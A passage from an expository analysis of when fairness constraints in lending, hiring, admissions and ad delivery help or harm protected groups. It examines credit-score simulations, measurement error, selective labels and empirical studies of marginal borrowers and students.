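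The Federal Reserve reported a mean score of 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people and 25.6 for Black people, where each score is the person's percentile in the population. In the sample, 52.6% of Black people and 16.3% of white people were in the lowest fifth of scores. The white distribution dominated the Black one in the sense just described. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), which uses the same data, describes white scores as almost uniformly spread and nearly half of Black scores as falling in the lowest two classes. The Black distribution therefore looks more like the bottom-heavy version of group A than like the other two versions.

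The simulation included only Black borrowers (18% of the population) and white borrowers (82%). The score changes were +75 and −150, as in the running example. Liu and colleagues estimated the chance of repayment at each score separately for each group, because Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers with the same score. This relaxes the model's assumption that a given score implies the same chance of repayment for everyone, but it doesn't change how the outcome curve is drawn.

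They then calculated what a profit-maximising bank would do under each rule, for two assumptions about its losses. The results for Black borrowers were:

| Bank's loss on a default, for a gain of 1 | Bank's break-even point | Unconstrained rule | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | No active harm | No active harm | Active harm |
| 10 | 90.9% | No active harm | No active harm | No active harm |

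With a loss of 4, equal opportunity and the unconstrained rule changed the mean score of Black borrowers by about the same amount. For white borrowers, the fairness rules mainly reduced the bank's profit.

As in the running example, parity is safer when the bank is more cautious. A more cautious bank leaves more of the disadvantaged group's good borrowers without loans and approves fewer people in the other group. If the bank's break-even point rises from 80% to 90.9% while the disadvantaged group's stays at 66.7%, the range between the two nearly doubles.

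In the running example, let A make up 18% of applicants, as in the simulation. When the bank's loss is 4, the borrowers whom parity adds repay 65% of the time, which is just too little to help the group by the average-success test. When the loss is 10, parity adds different borrowers, who repay 80% of the time, and that is enough to help.

With an 18% share and a loss of 4, parity does only relative harm in the running example, but it did active harm in the simulation. The real Black score distribution had even more people at the bottom than bottom-heavy A does, at least by the data's measure of repayment.

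### What the simulation measured and what it assumed

Liu and colleagues had data on score distributions and default rates, but not on how a loan affects the borrower's score or the bank's gains and losses. They took the groups' population shares from national demographic data, although the shares among a bank's applicants are what matter to the bank.

The measured default rates are not quite what the model needs, because the data count a person as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. The Federal Reserve's version also counts new debts with collection agencies. A borrower who repaid the bank in full but fell behind on a credit card would count as having defaulted, though the bank would have lost nothing and the borrower's score would probably have fallen even without the loan.

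By the any-account measure, 65.9% of Black people in the sample defaulted and 34.1% succeeded. If 34.1% were the repayment rate on a new loan, lending to everyone in the group would lower its mean score by about 73 points. But among Black people who had opened new accounts in the second half of 2003, only 21.7% defaulted on one of those accounts by the end of 2004. Their success rate of 78.3% is above the 66.7% that the test requires.

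The same is true near the bottom of the scale. About 18% of people in the lowest fifth of scores got new credit in those six months, and about 16% of the accounts went bad. The Federal Reserve excluded student loans and some kinds of bill from this count. If the assumed score changes are right, these loans did not do active harm by the average-success test.

However, lenders had chosen these borrowers, and the Federal Reserve thought that defaults would probably have been more common if more people with low scores had received credit. The figures therefore don't show how often the extra borrowers under parity would have repaid. They suggest that the simulation underestimates how often borrowers repay a particular loan, and so overestimates the harm from lending to a given share of the group. Parity could still have been harmful, because a bank using the higher repayment rates would also have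 lent to more people in both groups.

The assumed penalty of 150 points is easier to check. Apollo's *Households with higher FICO scores are harder hit* (2025), an investment firm's chart of figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the average fall in credit scores after a new student-loan delinquency:

| Score before the delinquency | Average change |
|---|---|
| Below 620 | −87 |
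| 620 to 659 | −143 |
| 660 to 719 | −165 |
| 720 to 759 | −165 |
| 760 or higher | −171 |

A penalty of 150 points is about right for people with middling scores but much too high for people below 620, whom parity is most likely to add. In the 2003 data, people with a score of 620 had about an 82% chance of repaying, so everyone in bands 3, 4 and 5 of the running example would score below 620. If a default lowered those borrowers' scores by 87 points instead of 150, and everything else stayed the same, parity would no longer cause active harm, because it would raise the bottom-heavy group's mean by 10.4 points instead of lowering it by 5.6. Almost all of the relative harm would disappear too, since the gain under the unconstrained rule is 10.5 points.

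This doesn't refute the 2018 result, because the assumed gain of 75 points may also be too high, and the break-even point depends on the ratio of the penalty to the gain. If repayment raised these borrowers' scores by only 43.5 points, a penalty of 87 would put their break-even point back at 66.7%, and parity would do relative harm again. The student-loan figures also describe a different kind of debt and a different period. Still, they show that the answer for a bottom-heavy group can depend on how far a default lowers scores that are already low, so an assessor should check the figure of 150 before using it.

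Other researchers have tended to copy it. WhyNot, an open-source package for simulating decisions, defaults to gains of 75, penalties of 150 and a bank loss of 4. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* also uses the score changes from the 2018 paper, but makes the two groups equal in size for simplicity, which removes one of the main causes of harm because parity is most dangerous to small groups. Because of this copying, several papers that reach similar conclusions from these data may be less independent evidence than they seem. Liu has published the code for the original figures in *delayedimpact*, so anyone can try other assumptions.

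### The age of the data

The scores date from 2003, and scoring models, lending practices and the population have all changed since then. Researchers still use them (most recently Valdrighi and colleagues, in November 2026), largely because few public datasets link credit scores to race.

The gap between the groups has lasted. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. In 2020, the average score on VantageScore 4.0, a newer scoring model, was 719 for white people and 621 for Black people. The gap was about as wide at age 60 as at age 25. People with the same score also still default at different rates depending on their group. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people became seriously delinquent on some debt within four years.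 Horwich (2026), in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, reports that the researchers traced this difference to the information in credit files rather than to one company's scoring method, so it probably doesn't depend on which score they used.

These findings make it reasonable to expect that a bank with no constraint would still select a smaller share of Black applicants. They don't establish whether parity would still do active harm, because a 98-point gap in average scores could come from either a bottom-heavy or a middle-heavy distribution. To find out for a lender today, an assessor would need its applicants' current score distribution, the repayment rate at each score for the loan in question, and an up-to-date estimate of how repayment and default change a borrower's score.

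## Checking the inputs: score errors, the cost of rejection and evidence on marginal cases

The running example gives exact answers because its inputs are hypothetical. A real bank's scores contain errors, few people have measured what a refusal costs the applicant, and a bank knows least about the people a fairness rule would add, because it has rarely lent to anyone like them. Any of these gaps can reverse the verdict on a rule. (A regulator can also misjudge the bank's gains and losses, which does harm by a different route.)

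### Scores that are too low or too high

Liu and colleagues considered a bank that systematically underestimates the scores of group A. The bank sees an estimated score, X + e(X), in which the error e is never positive, so fewer members of A appear to be above any cut-off than really are. Their Proposition 4.1 states that the bank selects fewer people from A than it would with accurate scores, both under the unconstrained rule and under demographic parity. Without a constraint, it rejects some borrowers whose true scores are above its break-even point. Under parity, the next borrower from A always looks worse than they are, so the bank stops raising the common selection rate too soon. For equal opportunity, the same result needs a further condition on the true positive rates, because the errors also distort the bank's estimate of how many people in A would repay.

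We can see the effect by keeping the recorded scores of the running example and changing the truth behind them. Suppose everyone in A below the top band really belongs one band higher, or everyone above the bottom band really belongs one band lower. The bank acts on the recorded scores, so it selects the same people in every case, but the effect on A's mean score changes:

| Where A's members really belong | Unconstrained rule (20% selected) | Parity with A at 18% of applicants (50% selected) | Parity with A at 10% of applicants (75% selected) |
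|---|---|---|---|
| One band higher than recorded | +12.8 | +20.6 | +16.9 |
| As recorded | +10.5 | +9.4 | −5.6 |
| One band lower than recorded | +6.0 | −7.5 | −22.5 |

If the scores are one band too low, an assessor who trusts them will predict active harm at a 10% share when parity would help. This is partly because A's members are better borrowers than they appear, and partly because the unconstrained bank lends to too few of them. With accurate scores it would lend to 30% of A, and parity would be a relative improvement only at rates between 30% and 75%. With the mistaken scores it lends to 20%, and any higher rate is a relative improvement, even lending to everyone. Liu and colleagues conclude that anyone arguing for a fairness rule should account for possible measurement error.

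For a small group, parity does better than the unconstrained rule only if the score error is fairly large. If only half the people in each of the lower four bands belonged one band higher, parity would help at an 18% share (+15.0 against +11.6 for the unconstrained rule) but would still cause relative harm at a 10% share (+5.6 against +11.6).

An assessor should also check the direction of the error, because a disadvantaged group's scores can be too high as well as too low. The 2003 American credit scores underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default. A bank that used one repayment curve for everyone would be closer to the bottom row of the table than the top, so an assessor with enough data should estimate a separate curve for each group, as the 2018 simulation did.

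Hiring fits the assumption of Proposition 4.1 better. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh, 2025) cites an experiment in which applicants with African-American names received fewer interview callbacks than applicants with white-sounding names and otherwise identical résumés, and a meta-analysis that found little improvement in recent decades. The paper works out the best way for an employer to search through candidates one at a time, paying for each interview, while satisfying a rule such as demographic parity.

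To equalise hiring rates, the employer should add the same amount to the estimated value of every candidate in one group and subtract it from the estimated value of every candidate in the other. This leaves the order of candidates within each group unchanged. It is also the right kind of correction if the employer has underestimated everyone in a group equally. However, the adjustment may be larger or smaller than the error, because parity sets its size by the gap in hiring rates.

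An employer can apply the rule to interviews instead of jobs. In the model of Aminian and colleagues, an interview reveals a candidate's true value, so an employer that interviews more people from A may find those it underestimated without having to hire the rest. The best way to do this is to treat interviews with the minority group as if they cost less than they do, which can change the order in which the employer considers candidates within a group. Lending has no close equivalent, since a bank mostly finds out whether people repay by lending to them.

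### Outcomes the bank never sees

A bank that lends only to bands 1 and 2 learns nothing about how often people in the other three bands would repay its loans. In the running example, those three bands contain 80% of group A, including everyone a fairness rule would add. This problem is usually called selective labels, because the label (repaid or defaulted) exists only for the people the bank selected.

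*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that a bank cannot make up for missing repayment rates by measuring fairness only among its own borrowers. For example, equal opportunity compares the share of people in each group who would repay and who get a loan. Among borrowers, that share is always 100% in both groups, so the gap is zero whatever the bank does. A regulator can check demographic parity without knowing who would have repaid, because it depends only on selection rates. This makes it easier to tell whether the bank is complying, but predicting what compliance will do to A still requires the missing repayment rates.

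The bank can fill the gaps with predictions, but errors in those predictions affect its measure of fairness. Suppose it lends to 20 of every 100 people in A, of whom 18 repay. Of the 80 it refuses, 39.5 would have repaid, so its true positive rate is 18 out of 57.5, or 31.3%. If it underestimates the refused applicants' chance of repaying by 10 percentage points, it will count only 31.5 missed repayers and calculate a rate of 36.4%. The bank will believe it is reaching more of A's good borrowers than it is, and will do less than equal opportunity requires. In the paper's notation, the bank's figure is the true rate multiplied by 1 − rε/φ, where r is the share of the group it refuses, ε is the average error in its predictions for the refused applicants and φ is the share of the whole group it believes would repay. The distortion is largest for a group that the bank mostly refuses, which will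 usually be A.

A partial remedy is to give extra weight to borrowers who resemble the people the bank refused. This works only if the bank has accepted some such people. A strict cut-off leaves none below it, and if there are very few, the estimate depends heavily on them. The paper's algorithm therefore rewards the bank for sometimes accepting people it would otherwise refuse. In partly simulated tests, the algorithm did about as well as one that could see everyone's true label. Some of these extra loans will default, however, which harms the borrowers as well as the bank.

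### The cost of being turned down

The base model assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. Liu and colleagues give a way to relax this. Let Δ₊(x) be the average effect of being selected at score x and Δ₋(x) the average effect of being refused. The change in the group's mean is then

Δμ = Σ π(x)[τ(x)Δ₊(x) + (1 − τ(x))Δ₋(x)].

Rearranging gives

Δμ = Σ π(x)τ(x)[Δ₊(x) − Δ₋(x)] + Σ π(x)Δ₋(x).

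The first sum is the original formula with the effect of selection replaced by the effect of selection minus the effect of rejection. The second sum doesn't depend on whom the bank selects, so it only moves the outcome curve up or down. The curve stays concave as long as Δ₊ − Δ₋ rises with the score.

In the running example, suppose every refusal lowers the applicant's score by the same amount:

| Points lost on rejection | Unconstrained (20% selected) | 50% selected | 75% selected | Best rate for A |
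|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10.5 | +9.4 | −5.6 | 30% |
| 5 | +6.5 | +6.9 | −6.9 | 30% |
| 20 | −5.5 | −0.6 | −10.6 | 50% |
| 30 | −13.5 | −5.6 | −13.1 | 50% |

If each rejected applicant loses 20 points, a parity rate of 50% leaves A better off than the unconstrained rule does (−0.6 against −5.5). Any loss above 3.75 points is enough for this. A parity rate of 75% remains worse for A than the unconstrained rule until the loss reaches about 29 points. So parity's mild harm when A makes up 18% of applicants depends on rejection causing almost no loss, while the more serious harm at a 10% share persists until the loss is much larger.

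Liu and colleagues note that a denied credit inquiry may lower a person's score, but only slightly compared with a default. Even a small drop could matter at the 50% rate. However, successful applicants also get an inquiry on their records. The drop should count as a loss from rejection only if the assumed changes of +75 and −150 already include the inquiry's effect on borrowers. Otherwise, it lowers the scores of accepted and rejected applicants equally and doesn't affect which rule is better.

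The harm from refusal may also depend on who is refused. If refusal lowers scores by 20 points only for people who would have repaid, the 50% rate still does better than the unconstrained rule (+5.4 against +2.6), but the 75% rate doesn't match the unconstrained rule until the loss reaches about 55 points. Most of the people the bank adds when the rate rises from 50% to 75% would default, so refusing them harms the group less.

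A cost of rejection also changes what counts as active harm. If each rejection lowers a person's score by 20 points, every selection rate lowers A's mean, because the bank hurts some people by lending to them and others by refusing them. Liu and colleagues say that their results carry over if the unconstrained rule still doesn't lower the group's mean, which in this example holds for drops of up to about 13 points per rejection. Above that, an assessor learns more by comparing the rules with each other than by comparing each with the group's starting point.

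Equal opportunity looks worse once rejection has a cost, in the case where it makes the bank select too few people. In the earlier example of this, it cut lending to A from 30% of the group to 18.8%, which did relative harm only. If a refusal costs between about 15 and 27 points, the same cut does active harm, while the unconstrained rule does not. (People may also respond to refusals by giving up on credit, which matters more when decisions repeat.)

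### Borrowers on the margin

Ideally, a lender would approve some applicants at random, and an assessor would compare them with similar applicants whom the lender refused. This comparison measures Δ₊ − Δ₋ directly, including whatever the refused applicants lost. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes such an experiment with a South African lender that made four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. The typical loan was $127, about 40% of the borrower's monthly income.

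In late 2004, loan officers at eight branches sorted the new applicants they would normally have refused into hopeless cases, which the experiment excluded, and 787 marginal ones. A computer then randomly marked 325 of the marginal applicants for approval and the other 462 for refusal. The officers had a financial incentive to avoid risk, and only 53% of those marked for approval got a loan. Karlan and Zinman therefore compared everyone marked for approval with everyone marked for refusal. Surveyors who did not know about the experiment interviewed 626 of the households 6 to 12 months later, and a credit bureau supplied credit scores after roughly one and two years.

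| Outcome | Effect of being marked for approval |
|---|---|
| In work at the time of the survey | +11 percentage points |
| Someone in the household went hungry in the past 30 days | −5.8 percentage points |
| Household income above the poverty line | +7.4 percentage points |
| Perceived stress | 8% higher |
| Has a credit score after one year | +7.6 percentage points |
| Has a credit score after two years | +6.7 percentage points |
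| Level of the score, for those who have one | No detectable change |

The results for poverty and stress narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance. Only about half of those marked for approval got a loan, so the effect on people who did would be about twice as large. All the applicants had a job when they applied, so the difference in employment suggests that some people who were refused lost jobs that a loan would have helped them keep, perhaps by paying for transport.

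These results don't support the harm that the 2018 simulation assumed. The marginal borrowers repaid in full 71.5% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the lender's ordinary new borrowers. If repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150, a repayment rate of 71.5% would raise scores by an average of about 11 points per loan. The experiment was too small to confirm a gain of that size, but it ruled out an average fall of more than about 25 points per loan.

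The marginal loans also made money, about $32 each by a cautious estimate. The lender's staff had been refusing people it could have lent to at a profit. In the base model, a bank already lends to everyone it expects to profit from. A fairness rule could do more good when that assumption is false.

British evidence is less encouraging. An early draft of the study of high-cost loans by Liberman and colleagues, *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation* (2017), describes how they separated the effect of a loan from the kind of person who takes one. The lender assigned applicants to loan officers at random within each branch, and some officers were more lenient than others. Comparing 51,355 first-time applicants by the leniency of their officer showed that a loan lowered the average borrower's score by 4.7% within the same quarter. That is about 25 points, for loans averaging only £288. (The draft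 also reported more defaults later on, but the published version found no effect on repayment.)

A second comparison in the draft was between applicants just above and just below the lender's minimum score. Those above it were 25 percentage points more likely to take out a loan, but the two groups' scores did not differ, either immediately or a year later. The harm therefore fell mainly on people whose credit reputation was not already poor.

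*How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?* is the best support for the assumed harm because it found a persistent rise in defaults among people just above the lenders' cut-offs. Liberman and colleagues found no rise at their lender's cut-off. The first study deserves more weight as a description of the British market because it covers nearly all of that market, while the second covers one lender. The American studies that found little effect on credit scores are weak evidence that payday loans are harmless. As the 2017 draft points out, American payday lenders don't report to the main credit bureaus, so their loans don't appear in the credit files used to calculate scores.

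All of this evidence concerns small, expensive loans to people near a lender's cut-off. We can infer little from it about people far below the cut-off, such as the 705 applicants whom the South African loan officers ruled out from the start. When group A makes up a tenth of applicants in the running example, parity harms the group mainly through loans to such people. The studies are therefore more informative about mild constraints than about strict ones.

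### Students on the margin

There is a longer dispute over the same question in university admissions. The mismatch hypothesis is that affirmative action harms some of the students it favours, because they would do better at a less selective university where they were as well prepared as their classmates. In the model's terms, the university's selection rate for the group would be past the peak of the group's outcome curve.

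The best-known version of the argument, still disputed, came in 2004 from Richard Sander, a law professor at UCLA. He claimed that racial preferences led Black students to attend law schools where they struggled and then failed the bar exam more often. *Amicus Brief Empirical Scholars* (2022) cites several replies from 2005, including an empirical critique by Chambers, Clydesdale, Kidder and Lempert and a paper by Daniel Ho on whether attending a better law school causes Black students to fail the bar. In *Lawsuit against the UC is about advocating for data transparency*, Sander (2018) countered that six peer-reviewed articles had found strong evidence of law school mismatch and that none had found the idea untenable.

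California's Proposition 209, which ended affirmative action at the state's public universities in 1998, provides a natural experiment for undergraduates. Before then, the University of California used cut-offs much like the group-specific ones in the model. In one archived example, Berkeley guaranteed a place to applicants who scored above 7,150 on an index of grades and test results, but set the threshold at 6,500 for Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants.

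*Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility After California's Proposition 209* (Bleemer, 2021) tracks everyone who applied to the University of California as a first-year student from 1994 to 2002, including those who enrolled elsewhere. It compares the change in outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants after the ban on affirmative action with the change for white and Asian applicants with similar academic records. The ban sent Black and Hispanic applicants to less selective universities. Among the least prepared quarter of these applicants, the share who earned a degree fell by 4.3 percentage points. Across all Black and Hispanic applicants, the share earning a degree in science or engineering fell by 1.0 point, and average wages between the ages of 24 and 34 fell by 5%. These results contradict the mismatch hypothesis, which predicts that outcomes would improve, especially for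 the least prepared.

These are averages over all applicants, many of whom would have gone to the same university either way, so the effect on those who changed university was probably larger. The fall in wages was among Hispanic applicants, and Bleemer found no evidence of a fall among Black applicants. His results are evidence against the claim that affirmative action harmed Black applicants, but they don't show that it raised their earnings.

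*Affirmative action and university fit* finds some support for mismatch in the same reform. Graduation rates among minority students at the University of California rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban, and the paper attributes 18% of the rise, or about 0.8 points, to a better match between students and campuses. The matching effects were strongest for the least prepared students. Bleemer argues that earlier studies of this kind had too little information to separate the effect of the policy from changes in who applied and enrolled. A university's graduation rate can rise because its weaker applicants now go elsewhere, whether or not those applicants are better off. His approach is closer to what the model requires because it follows the people the university turned away.

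Sander rejected Bleemer's findings. The College Fix's *UC study claims affirmative action ban hurt minorities but won't release data* quotes him as saying that minority enrolment at the university was higher within a couple of years of the ban, and that the number of minority science graduates roughly tripled by 2014. The Civil Rights Project replied in its *Fact Sheet on UC URM grad rates enrollment* that his rebuttal did not seriously engage with Bleemer's data or methods. Totals like these can rise for many reasons, such as growth in applicants, and Bleemer used the comparison with white and Asian applicants to allow for such trends.

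On present evidence, the assumption that selection hurts marginal candidates looks weaker for Californian undergraduates than for British payday borrowers. One reason may be that a student rejected by Berkeley usually goes to another university, so the effect of admission depends on the difference between the two. The more selective university may offer more even to a student who finds the work hard. Copying the lending model's penalty for default into an admissions model would mean assuming that students who struggle are worse off for having been admitted, which is the point in dispute.

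### Whether the mean score measures welfare

Lenders designed credit scores to protect themselves by predicting default, and a score need not rise and fall with the borrower's welfare. Karlan and Zinman compared credit scores with an index of work, income, food, health and state of mind. Among applicants who had a score, its correlation with the index was −0.10, so people with higher scores were, if anything, doing slightly worse. Having a score at all had a correlation of +0.12 with the index. An assessor who looked only at the change in mean score would have concluded that the South African loans had no effect, and would have missed their effects on jobs and hunger.

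The score still matters, since a lower one can reduce people's access to bank credit, as it did in the British study. A 50-point fall lowers the mean by the same amount wherever it occurs, but its effect on an applicant depends on the starting score. The South African lender rarely lent to anyone scoring below 600 and almost never to anyone below 550. A fall from 640 to 590 would therefore have shut an applicant out of its loans, while a fall from 800 to 750 might have made no difference.

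Liu and colleagues point out that many of their results hold if Δ stands for any change in well-being, so an assessor could replace score points with income or months in work. But a concave outcome curve requires Δ to rise with the score, and with these measures it might not. A loan might help most when the borrower has a low score and no other way to pay for an emergency. If so, lending to the highest scorers first is no longer best for the group, and the mean change could fall at first and rise later as lending expands.

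A good measure of welfare does not settle how to add up gains and losses. When A makes up 18% of applicants in the running example, parity does slight relative harm, although nearly two thirds of the borrowers it adds are expected to repay and gain. Parity is therefore better if we count how many of these borrowers gain or lose, but slightly worse if we go by the mean.

Weighting losses more heavily than gains strengthens the case against parity. If each point lost counts as much as 1.5 points gained, the group's break-even point rises from 66.7% to 75%. Loans to band 3 then bring no net benefit, and parity cannot improve on the unconstrained rule at any population share. If losses count double, the break-even point reaches 80%, the same as the bank's. Above that weight, profitable loans can no longer be assumed to help the borrower.

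Liu and colleagues left variance and individual outcomes to future work, and the experiments suggest that both matter. In the South African data, the harm to mental health was significant for women but not for men. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports that men's symptoms of depression fell even though their stress rose.

Some of the effects may also fall on people who never applied for a loan. *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* reports a similar experiment with small businesses in Manila. Karlan and Zinman found some evidence that credit raised profits, apparently because the owners let unproductive workers go. An average over borrowers would include the profits but not the lost jobs, even if the workers belonged to the group the rule was meant to protect.

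## Other ways a parity rule can harm the group it protects

Suppose selection never lowers anyone's score, so every loan is good for the borrower. Over-selection then does no damage, and any rule that raises group A's selection rate helps the group. A parity rule can still leave A worse off, either because the regulator chose the wrong quantity to equalise or because the institution chooses a way to comply that helps nobody.

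### When the regulator misjudges what a loan is worth

Every parity rule assumes something about how much people gain from being selected. *Protecting the Protected Group* makes this assumption explicit by having a regulator assign each borrower an assumed utility, u, from getting a loan. The bank must then give both groups the same average u per member. If u is 1 for everyone, the rule is demographic parity. If u is 0 for people who default and 1/s for people who repay, where s is their group's repayment rate, the rule is equal opportunity. The borrowers' true utility, v, may differ from u, and the regulator cannot observe it.

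In the paper's lending example, a loan is worth the same to everyone, but the regulator imposes equal opportunity, which counts only loans to people who repay. The bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment chance of two thirds. With 21 applicants in each group, the example looks like this:

| Applicants in each group | Chance of repayment in A | Chance of repayment in B |
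|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 75% |
| 7 | 0% | 75% |
| 7 | 0% | 25% |

Without a constraint, the bank lends to 7 people in A and 14 in B. Group A gets half as many loans as B, so it is the disadvantaged group by true utility. The regulator's measure treats B as disadvantaged, because the bank lends to all of A's repayers but only six sevenths of B's. The bank could comply by lending to the last 7 applicants in B, at an expected loss of 8.75, or by refusing one of the 7 good borrowers in A, at a loss of 1, so it refuses the borrower in A. Group B gains nothing, and A gets 6 loans instead of 7.

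This is the under-selection that equal opportunity can cause, and the paper's Theorem 4 gives a general condition for avoiding it. If u and v agree on which group is worse off under the unconstrained rule, equalising u never lowers that group's true welfare. The proof uses the maximum profit the bank can make from each group at each level of average u. That profit rises to a peak at the unconstrained level and then falls, so the bank's best common level lies between the two groups' peaks. Equalising therefore raises average u in the group where it was lower, or leaves it unchanged. The most profitable way for the bank to raise it is to keep everyone it already lends to and add more people, which helps the group by any measure that treats loans as good. If u and v disagree, average u falls in the group that is truly disadvantaged.

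The regulator therefore only has to rank the groups correctly, but ranking them by selection rate can give the wrong order. Suppose a bank lends an average of $5,000 to 30% of its younger applicants and an average of $10,000 to 20% of its older applicants. If a loan's value is proportional to its size, the younger group is worse off, because it receives $1,500 per applicant while the older group receives $2,000. Demographic parity would treat the older group as disadvantaged and could cut lending to the younger one.

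The regulator can also misjudge utilities somewhat and still get the order right. If u is within a factor α of v for every borrower, the order is right whenever the groups' average assumed utilities differ by a factor of more than α². In the running example, the unconstrained bank selects 75% of B and 20% of A, a factor of 3.75, so demographic parity would be safe for A even if the regulator had misjudged the value of some loans by a factor of 1.9.

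All of this holds only if loans benefit borrowers on average at every score. The paper says that negative expected utilities would not change its results, but the running example is a counterexample to Theorem 4. When A makes up a tenth of applicants, it is the worse-off group by both selection rate and change in mean score, yet parity does it active harm. An assessor has to rule out over-selection before relying on the theorem.

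### Stricter rules that cut selection in both groups

If a bank can set a separate cut-off for each group, demographic parity never makes it select a smaller share of A. But many machine-learning systems apply one formula to everyone. Hu and Chen (2019) studied one of these, the support vector machine, in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*. A support vector machine scores each applicant with a weighted sum of their features and accepts those who score above zero. Training chooses the weights that best fit past outcomes.

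Selection rates are hard to optimise directly, so the system Hu and Chen analysed instead limits the covariance between score and group membership to at most ε. This amounts to limiting the gap between the two groups' average scores, and a smaller ε makes the rule stricter. Hu and Chen measured each group's welfare by the share of its members the system accepts.

They found that a slightly smaller ε can change the weights and worsen the fit without changing any decisions. When a decision changes, it can change in either direction. If one applicant's acceptance becomes a rejection, one group loses, the other gains nothing and the institution's predictions get worse. A decision-maker who always prefers the smaller ε therefore violates the Pareto principle, which requires a planner to favour an option that everyone affected favours.

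An invented example with four applicants in each group shows how both groups can lose:

| | Scores in A | Scores in B | Gap in average score | Accepted in A | Accepted in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser rule | +1, +1, −2, −4 | +3, +1, +1, −1 | 2 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Stricter rule | +3, −1, −1, −1 | +3, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The stricter rule achieves perfect equality, both in average scores and in acceptances, and three people lose their places. (Training would choose these weights only if no other weights that met the constraint fitted the data better.)

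Hu and Chen also varied ε on the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records, and traced the acceptance rates of women and men. The rates rose at some points and fell at others as the constraint tightened, and some stricter settings were Pareto-dominated by looser ones. These comparisons are between particular settings, so they don't establish that the strictest rule is worse for the disadvantaged group than no rule. An assessor still has reason to plot each group's acceptance rate at several values of ε before choosing one.

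### Equality by lowering the better-off group

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* makes a broader argument about levelling down, which is that parity constrains the gap between two groups but not the level at which they meet. Fairness software usually looks for the most accurate model that meets the constraint, and it loses the least accuracy by reversing the model's least certain decisions. This turns uncertain rejections into acceptances in the worse-off group and uncertain acceptances into rejections in the better-off group. The paper reports results from tutorial examples in two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and both reached parity this way.

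The paper illustrates this harm with a hypothetical system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can catch more of these cases by reclassifying Black patients with uncertain predictions as high risk, though this leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point, reclassifying more Black patients would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap may still remain. To close it, the system has to reclassify some white patients as low risk, which leaves more of their cancers undetected without helping any Black patients.

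So far, only the better-off group has lost anything, but the paper argues that the protected group can lose too, through stigma, weaker social solidarity and a missed chance to fix the underlying problem with better data or better access to care. The protected group can also lose directly. In computer vision research that the paper cites, most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group. Institutions can easily overlook this because they tend to report only the gap between the groups, not the rates themselves.

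### Meta's housing advertisements

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests a constraint of this kind on a live platform. In 2022 Meta settled allegations by the US Department of Justice that it discriminated in how it delivered housing advertisements. It agreed to bring the racial and gender mix of an advertisement's audience close to the mix of the people eligible to see it. Meta's system does this by adjusting the advertiser's bid in the auction for each viewer. If we count seeing an advertisement as being selected, the requirement is close to demographic parity.

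The settlement does not stop the total audience from shrinking. It also measures balance by showings instead of people, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

To isolate the system's effect, Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical advertisements, one labelled as housing, which switched the system on, and one without the label. They advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product rather than housing, because Meta requires the label on real housing advertisements. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, aimed at a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters balanced by race and gender. They used three audiences for each advertisement and tested race and gender separately, which made 36 pairs.

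The system worked by the settlement's measure. In all 18 race tests, the racial mix was within 10 percentage points of the estimated target with the system and more than 10 points away without it. But the advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.0%. In four of the six tests for the hair product, the advertisement reached fewer people in both of the groups compared. Meta's delivery had favoured Black women for this advertisement, so the system reduced the number of Black users who saw it.

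The two copies in each pair went to different audiences so that they would not bid against each other. Competition from other advertisers could therefore explain some of the difference in any one pair, so the averages over 36 pairs are more reliable than the six hair-product tests.

Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 equally between four campaigns aimed at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of another 36 comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did for the same money. The researchers acknowledge that equal budgets don't guarantee equal exposure, but the result suggests that much of the loss came from Meta's method rather than from the goal of a balanced audience.

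### Institutions that invest less in prediction

A lender pays for the data and models behind its scores, and a fairness rule can change its return on that spending. In *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022) compared equal opportunity with what they call equal treatment, a single cut-off for both groups.

In their model, the lender chooses a level of effort, s. Good applicants' scores are spread evenly between γs and 1, and bad applicants' scores between 0 and 1 − γs. With no effort, both ranges run from 0 to 1, so the lender can't use scores to tell good applicants from bad ones. As effort increases, the ranges overlap less, and the overlap shrinks faster in group B than in group A because γ is larger for B.

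Under a single cut-off, a lender that predicts better can lower it by the same amount for both groups and accept more good applicants. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to lower A's cut-off further than B's, which lets in more of A's bad applicants. The lender therefore earns less from each unit of effort and invests less (Theorem 1), and its profit is also lower.

Equal opportunity has two opposing effects on good applicants in A. It lowers A's cut-off relative to B's, which helps them, but it also makes the lender's predictions worse, which makes the lender more cautious with everyone. The second effect is larger when A is risky enough, meaning that the lender would lose much more by accepting all of A's bad applicants than it would gain by accepting all the good ones. Here are some results from the paper's formulas for two groups that differ only in γ, which is 1 for B and 0.5 for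 A. Accepting all of a group's good applicants earns the lender 1, and effort costs 1.21s/(1 − s).

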